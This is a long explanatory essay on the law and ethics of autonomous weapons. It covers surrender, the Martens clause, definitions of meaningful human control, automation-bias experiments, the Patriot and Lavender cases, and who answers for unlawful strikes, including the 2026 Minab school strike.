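Soldiers may not attack an enemy who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or one who is defenseless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They also may not deny quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A person's status can change within seconds, so no one can determine it before activating a weapon.

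Recognizing a surrender is difficult even for people. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. If an army used large numbers of weapons that could not make such distinctions, they would probably strike people who were already wounded, which the ICRC believes might amount to denial of quarter.

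Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that artillery crews don't see people surrender either. The Protocol protects a person whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as out of the fight, and a gunner 20 kilometers away usually cannot recognize anyone. The comparison is much weaker for a drone that films one soldier from ten meters away before it strikes, because a human pilot watching that video would often notice a surrender. Iraqi soldiers were able to surrender to a US Navy reconnaissance drone in 1991, and Russian soldiers to Ukrainian drones more recently, because people were watching through the cameras. Restricting autonomous weapons to vehicle targets only reduces the problem, since a tank crew can also surrender.

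### Whether existing law is enough

Since May 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on all others. It derives much of this from existing law, but accepts that the law leaves some questions unanswered and that states interpret it differently. Some of its reasons have little to do with the battlefield. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire weapons that target people, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use such force only as a last resort.

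Landmines are the ICRC's main precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and 1996, and most then banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because the restrictions had not protected civilians well enough. The 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, much as the ICRC would leave radar-hunting munitions legal. The precedent also shows that a ban can be fragile. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left it.

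In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that existing law already provides the necessary prohibitions and regulations. It also warned that new bans could keep less precise weapons in use and so harm civilians. The United States and six other governments had earlier proposed draft articles on how to apply existing law. The articles would let soldiers rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they do so in good faith and with due diligence, considering how well the functions perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. Czechia later joined the sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

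The claimed benefits are plausible. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), another US statement, lists five ways in which the technology could reduce risks to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better forecasts of a strike's effects
- faster and more accurate identification, selection and engagement of targets
- less need to fire immediately in self-defense.

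Only the fourth benefit clearly requires a weapon that selects its own targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave most of these benefits available. The list also describes what the technology could do, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of civilian casualties from autonomous and ordinary weapons in similar operations.

Like the ICRC, Human Rights Watch would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would also ban any weapon that by its nature operates without meaningful human control, even if its behavior is predictable. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most states at that year's Geneva talks wanted a new treaty, while a minority thought existing law was sufficient.

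Schmitt wrote his 2013 article largely in response to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. He argued that critics were confusing weapons that are illegal in themselves with weapons that could be used illegally. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus may still be lawful in a desert or at sea, where it would not encounter buses. This distinction is correct under existing law, and the ICRC's analysis also makes it. But Schmitt's example depends on commanders keeping the weapon away from civilians, and the ICRC wants a treaty to require this. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether states will observe such limits without a specific rule.

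### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that existing law already bans them through the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. In the Protocol's version, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch made this argument in *Heed the Call* (2018), contending that a machine without compassion cannot respect human life and dignity, and that widespread opposition to such weapons shows what public conscience demands. According to L'Osservatorio's summary, an ICRC meeting on ethics raised related concerns about the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

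States at the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that the Martens Clause applies to these weapons, but they disagree about what it does. Schmitt regards it as a safeguard for gaps in the law, and sees few gaps here because the rules on targeting cover every weapon. The United States uses the principles behind the clause as a guide where no specific rule applies. It draws the opposite conclusion from Human Rights Watch, arguing that if a new technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refusing to.

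In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the Martens Clause still applied and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The Court did not hold that the clause banned nuclear weapons in all circumstances, so it is hard to see how the clause could ban a radar-hunting munition.

Public conscience is also difficult to measure, and it is a poor basis for a binding prohibition because people's answers change so much with the wording of the question. In an Ipsos survey of 26 countries in late 2018, 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to support developing such weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect US troops.

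The ICRC excluded the Martens clause from its legal analysis, but warned that unclear limits on autonomous weapons could undermine the principles of humanity and public conscience. Those principles have more influence when governments decide whether to write a new rule. Revulsion at the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers helped persuade states to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, but the ban itself came from a protocol that states negotiated and ratified.

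## What human control means and whether it works

Under the law of war, a person must answer for every attack, but the law does not specify how closely that person has to direct a machine that selects its own targets. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to fill this gap. It competes with two looser official wordings, and all three assume that the person in charge will use judgment. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. People often catch a machine's mistakes when they can easily check its answers, but otherwise they often repeat them.

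### Where the phrase came from

The phrase entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In March 2013 a defense minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control." The next month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper. The ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire using its own sensors would be "only a small technical step," and "entirely legal" if the software properly applied the law of war.

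Article 36 argued that requiring only "human control" would rule out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It asked for meaningful human control over each attack and set three minimum requirements. The people planning and launching an attack must have adequate information about the area, the likely effects and why a particular target was suggested. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A single attack could include several targets, but control would end once a weapon moved on to targets that needed fresh consideration.

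Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war," according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. That November, Article 36 (2013) sent diplomats in Geneva a memo asking them to work out at what point human control stops being meaningful. By September 2025, 42 states were advocating meaningful human control in a joint statement at the Geneva talks, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

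Many of those who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" dropped the words "over individual attacks." The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that people could then take it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a navy that has tested a ship's gun thoroughly and can switch it off controls the weapon, even if nobody judges any particular shot.

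### Five parts that can be tested

A later background paper for the Geneva talks, Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, added predictable technology and the chance to intervene in time to the group's original requirements. Put in terms that an inspector could check, control has five parts:

- **Knowledge of the system.** The operator can explain what sets the weapon off, how often it makes mistakes and in what conditions it makes more of them.
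- **Knowledge of the context.** The operator has recent information about who and what is in the area. An inspector could ask how old the last picture is.
- **Limits on target, area and duration.** The weapon attacks only certain types of object, inside a set boundary and for a set time, and it enforces these limits even if it loses its radio link.
- **Time to decide.** The operator has at least as long as a proper check takes. An inspector could time both.
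- **Power to stop.** A command to abort reaches the weapon soon enough to prevent the strike, including when an enemy is jamming communications.

Strength in one part of human control can make up for weakness in another. A munition that nobody can recall may still be under adequate control if it searches a small, empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Over a town, the same munition would need a working stop command and someone monitoring it. A simple checklist would therefore produce odd results, even though each item on it can be measured.

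### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding definition in 2018, with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

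Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy ammunition trucks on a road in order to cut off supplies, but does not want to kill the wounded. One truck has unloaded its shells and is now carrying wounded people to a hospital. A drone that reacts only to the truck's shape will destroy it. That drone fails the tracking condition, because the commander's own reasons now count against the strike. A drone that detected the wounded and turned away would satisfy the condition even if no human was monitoring it.

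Suppose the engineers know that the software cannot recognize casualties but don't know that the army will use it on this road. The commander knows the road but believes the software can recognize casualties. Nobody understands both the machine and the situation, so the drone fails the tracing condition as well. Better documentation and training before the mission would fix this, but adding another person at the screen might not.

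On this account, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who clicks "approve" without understanding the software does little to satisfy either condition. The account's weakness is that tracking is very hard to verify. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter morally, and a drone that responds correctly in a thousand tests may miss one on its next mission. The five parts above are a cruder guide, but they are easier for a weapons inspector to use.

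### One weapon under three wordings

US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon applies this standard through testing and senior reviews. Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. The Cove quotes British policy as seeking meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement."

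The terms "control", "judgment" and "involvement" differ in how much they require of a person. "Control" implies that a person can direct the outcome. "Judgment" can be exercised hours before the strike, when a commander decides to launch. "Involvement" may mean only that a person took part at some stage. The table applies each wording to three uses of a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy. No government has published these answers, so each cell gives the most natural reading of the wording.

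| Use of the munition | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes, and the crew can stop it | Probably met | Met | Met |
| Searches a coast with several towns for nine hours, and nobody can recall it | Not met | Could be met if tests and the commander's assessment support the launch | Unclear, since it depends on whether setting limits before launch is enough |
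| Searches the same coast, but a person must approve each strike within five seconds, seeing only a confidence score | Not met | Probably met, since the standard does not require approval of each strike at all | Unclear, since a person is involved but can check very little |

The wordings agree when the weapon has tight limits. They diverge over the nine-hour search because a judgment made at launch can meet the American standard, while Article 36's would require someone to consider the surroundings of each radar. In the third case, a person technically decides everything, yet the arrangement fails the strictest wording most clearly. The law of war would apply to all three uses whatever the policy.

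### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, which went uncorrected because established practice favored the automated settings.

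In the Tornado case, the software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had covered generic threats but had not taught them to spot false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but never gave an order to fire, and the battery launched by itself because it was in automatic mode.

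The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have stopped the attack and had some time to do so, but they did not know how the system could fail or what was flying nearby. Errors were also likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. A Pentagon science panel later counted roughly 41,000 friendly flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly flights, even a low error rate could produce false targets, as it could for a system looking for tanks among civilian vehicles.

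Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice that deserves trust. The crew of the *Vincennes*, who misread accurate data about an Iranian airliner, came closer to algorithm aversion. A rule telling crews to distrust their software would therefore cause some disasters as well as prevent others.

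### Experiments on military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test of automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI program or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. The participant could then change their answer. For comparison, participants got no advice in some rounds.

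Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI program, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those who knew most. Trust in the AI's advice therefore seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with more. Participants also changed their answers more often in hard rounds and when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure reliance more than error.

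In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the advice by looking closely, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9% for the comparison group. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. These results are encouraging, but the cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, so the study cannot isolate the effect of military training.

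Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably too high. It covers 516 cadet rounds, about the number of all easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the software and there was nothing to reject.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting by building a replica of an actual targeting system and testing it in two experiments on 2,015 people from the Israeli military. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary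 Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky concludes that scholars have too readily assumed that officers approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result counts against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp claim. But it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and doesn't measure how many bad recommendations people catch. An officer could trust software slightly less than a colleague and still approve nearly everything from both. Participants in an experiment also know researchers are watching, and they do not have hundreds of other targets waiting.

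### When checking is hard

People do much worse when they cannot verify the machine's answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot also gave them an answer, chosen at random.

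The robot had told all participants that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time in a larger online version. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers designed the task to create doubt.

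Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. The radiologists could see the evidence themselves, but they had to interpret it. Identifying a fighter from phone records or a blurred video also requires interpretation, so it is more like reading a mammogram than matching the shape of a wing.

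Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the influence of advice depends on the kind of decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot was no more persuasive than the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. On questions without a clear answer, the last piece of advice can strongly influence people's choices, whether it comes from a robot or a human.

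In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with an obviously wrong grade. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the grade was labelled as AI-generated. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous. Grading is very different from targeting, but the finding suggests that testers should measure separately how often reviewers miss false accusations and how often they miss false reassurance.

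Explanations are a common remedy, but they can make a recommendation more convincing without making its errors easier to see. In the Israeli study, more detail removed the extra distrust of software. But in a trial with 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from its bad advice.

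### Lavender

The most disputed real case is Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that the software had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that roughly 10% of the identifications were wrong.

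The army rejected this account, according to The Cove. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the published figures "baseless in fact." Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

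If the reported figures were right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Checking that a suspect was male could not have caught a male civilian whom the software had wrongly marked. If the army's account is right, analysts examined each case independently and did exercise control. Records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would largely settle which account is right, but no such records are public. Even on the account that Kahn and colleagues prefer, much of the human judgment lay in setting the confidence level. A commander can answer for that decision, but it is not control over individual attacks as Article 36 defines it.

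Shereshevsky sees a larger danger in how many lawful targets software could find. The law of war permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often limited their attacks partly because they could identify only so many targets. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while software could produce 50 in a day. With the same staff, the time available to review each target would fall by more than 99%. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest, among other options, presuming a strike illegal if it relied on such software and the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. This rule would limit civilian harm even if reviewers approved too many strikes, though it might encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

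### The objection that control is too vague

Russia and India have resisted commitments on "human control" over nuclear weapons partly because the term has no agreed definition. Civilian law has a similar problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision in high-impact uses without defining adequate supervision.

But the law of war already depends on open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive," which armies make usable through manuals, training and legal advice. Lawmakers could also avoid the word "meaningful" by regulating the parts of control directly. For example, a rule could allow certain weapons to attack only military vehicles, within an area of a few square kilometers, and to search for no more than 30 minutes. However, fixed numbers suit only some weapons. Thirty minutes may be too long over a city and pointlessly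 short for a gun that defends a ship. A general duty of control combined with specific limits for particular uses would therefore work better than either alone.

### The objection that control costs speed

Militaries adopt AI largely to act faster than an enemy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control cancels this advantage, and proposes replacing such control with "meaningful human command." The conflict between speed and control arises in air combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who supervises armed drones while flying and might overlook a civilian aircraft in a list of targets that software produces quickly.

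People can sometimes exercise control in advance rather than at the moment of firing. A ship's crew can set its gun's limits beforehand because incoming missiles are more predictable than vehicles on a busy road.

Software can also save time that people could spend on checking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. An army that saves several hours on a planned strike can spend ten minutes of that time on review. It may choose to use the time for more strikes instead, but the technology does not require this.

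### The objection that approval becomes a formality

In a briefing for British lawmakers, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Software can also filter out options before a commander sees them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) attributes this problem to institutions that reward speed over deliberation.

The experiments suggest that review quality depends heavily on conditions an army can change. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. The Cove suggests a second approver for strikes that could harm many civilians, and a legal officer who asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's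 bias. These measures all take time, so they would be easier to apply to planned strikes than to air defense.

Armies could also measure whether human review works. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. During exercises, a targeting cell could plant known errors among the software's recommendations, at the pace its officers would face in war, and record how many they caught. If the officers approved most of the planted errors, the commander would have grounds to slow the process or stop using the software.

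## Who answers for an unlawful autonomous strike

A state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its armed forces even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. Convicting a person is much harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and whoever switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. Manufacturers could be liable in principle, but American law protects companies that supply the military. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises many of the same problems, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon.

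### The operator

The International Criminal Court tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Article 30 generally requires "intent and knowledge." A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events," which the Court has interpreted as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a factual mistake excludes guilt if it meant the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly believed that a weapon would attack only tanks therefore has a strong defense if it hits a bus.

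The defense weakens if the operator knew that mistakes were likely. Suppose the operator in the earlier example, where munitions search for tanks among civilian vehicles, has read the test results. The table covers the case in which errors are independent and the munitions strike everything they identify as a tank. Recklessness here means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | False-positive rate | Chance of hitting at least one | Knowledge under Article 30 | Recklessness |
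|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 2% | Almost 100% | Probably | Yes |
| 980 | 0.1% | 62% | Probably not | Probably |
| 80 | 0.1% | 8% | No | Depends on the reasons for the attack |

In the second row, the operator knows that the attack is more likely than not to hit a civilian vehicle but is not virtually certain that it will. Even in the first row, a conviction is uncertain, because the Statute's main offenses against civilians require "intentionally directing" an attack at them, and the operator could argue that the tanks were the target.

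Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites a 2003 ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The operator in the second row might therefore be guilty under customary law as that tribunal read it, but not under the ICC's general rule or the US military's interpretation.

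For American service members, a lesser charge is easier to prove. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points to dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to show that the accused personally had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and at least negligently failed to perform it, but not that the accused intended to hit civilians. With an autonomous weapon, the duty might be to use it only in the conditions in which engineers had tested it. The offense does not cover civilian officials or contractors.

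### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

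"Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30, but it applies to crimes that someone else commits. Software cannot commit a crime. If the operator lacked the necessary intent, the operator has not committed one either, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with ordering the attack, but would then have to meet the Article 30 test.

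A commander who learns that a munition has mistakenly hit two buses, and keeps launching it in the same conditions, can no longer plead ignorance. The duty to supervise is therefore a better legal basis for punishing a commander for repeated errors than for a first one.

### The developer and the manufacturer

The ICC cannot try a company, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons. An engineer could be guilty of assisting a crime, but ordinarily only if the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Supplying software with a known error rate does not meet that test.

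Civil law doesn't require criminal intent. In a typical American product liability case, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A targeting program that mistakes one vehicle in a thousand for a tank is not obviously defective, particularly if the maker disclosed the error rate and the army used the program in a crowded city against the maker's advice.

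Military suppliers have a defense that ordinary manufacturers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defense fits a custom-built missile better than commercial software that its maker updates every few weeks, since the government may never have approved precise specifications for the version in use.

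The other defense concerns combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. Congress had kept the government immune from claims arising out of wartime combat, and the court held that suing the contractors would defeat the purpose of that immunity. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that a good safety record for self-driving cars is little evidence that military AI is safe, because carmakers face pressure from regulators and courts and military AI operates without it.

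### The state

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which largely restate customary law, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, also makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. A state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Kumar says reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation.

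The rule still requires a violation, and it may fail on this point. According to Just Security, the American view is that an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful complies with the law even if the belief is wrong. A state that had tested a weapon thoroughly could therefore argue that an unforeseeable malfunction was not a violation and that it owed nothing.

Enforcement is the larger problem. Foreign courts generally treat a state as immune from lawsuits over its military operations, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. Iran based its case over Flight 655 on aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The aviation treaties would not cover a strike on a school, and the United States has since withdrawn from the friendship treaty.

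The attacking state usually makes a voluntary payment afterward. The United States relied partly on outdated maps when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, but no one was prosecuted.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He considered blaming the programmers, the commander, or the machine itself. The programmers could not predict everything the machine would do, and may have warned its users about that. The commander gave the order to deploy it but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons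 to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

Critics have three main replies, and each relies partly on law that does not yet exist.

| Reply | What existing law covers | What would have to change |
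|---|---|---|
| Punish recklessness | War crimes under customary law, on the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading | The Rome Statute and US military law would need offenses based on recklessness |
| Enforce the duty to supervise | Repeated errors, and dereliction of duty in US military law | Article 28 would have to cover harm by weapons as well as crimes by subordinates |
| Hold the state responsible | Any violation by its armed forces | States would have to accept liability for reasonable mistakes, and a court with jurisdiction |

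Recklessness is the best answer to Sparrow's argument about the commander. The commander chose the area, the hour and a weapon with a known error rate, though Sparrow is right that the commander did not choose the bus. People blame a drunk driver for a death without thinking the driver picked the victim. This answer fails only when the error was unforeseeable, and then it is less clear that anyone deserves punishment.

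State responsibility needs the least new law, but it doesn't fully meet Sparrow's objection, since he wanted a person to blame and a payment from a state's treasury punishes no one. It does more for victims. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons without proof that any individual was at fault. The people on the bus would be compensated even if the launch was careful. Her proposal would require a new treaty or a considerable change in what states accept as customary law.

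### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since about 2016. Satellite pictures from 2018 show a soccer pitch and painted walls.

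The public explanation of the mistake comes mostly from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the target database still listed the school as a military facility. One analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

The military then processed the site with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Maven sped up the preparation of target lists, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why it had not. The command's civilian protection team, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review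 the site. Such reviews were customary but not mandatory.

According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an initial internal report blamed human error and denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. This is compatible with later accounts that give AI a larger role, because people supplied the wrong classification and others may have trusted the software to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it.

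Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. In an American product liability case, the families could not use these additions to prove that the earlier version was defective, but could use them to show that a safer design was feasible if Palantir disputed that.

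Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude during the war. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, cites early reporting that the Minab school strike did not necessarily involve the Claude-based functions. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

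The Pentagon has published very little about the strike on an Iranian school. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. By October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

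### What it changes that people approved the target

Maven recommended targets and people approved them, so the strike falls outside Sparrow's argument, which concerns machines that choose their own targets. Each person who planned or approved the strike had a duty to verify targets, and relying on software does not remove that duty. If an autonomous weapon had picked the school itself, nobody would have approved that particular target, and investigators would have to ask whether activating the weapon was reasonable.

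However, even when humans make the decisions, it may be that none of them is guilty of a crime. The analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target, and the officers who chose it may never have seen the analyst's note. Criminal law generally does not combine what several people knew into one guilty mind. Prindle Institute (2026) argues that accountability gaps vary in size, and that software can create one even if it only proposes targets.

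In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the Pentagon officials' account.

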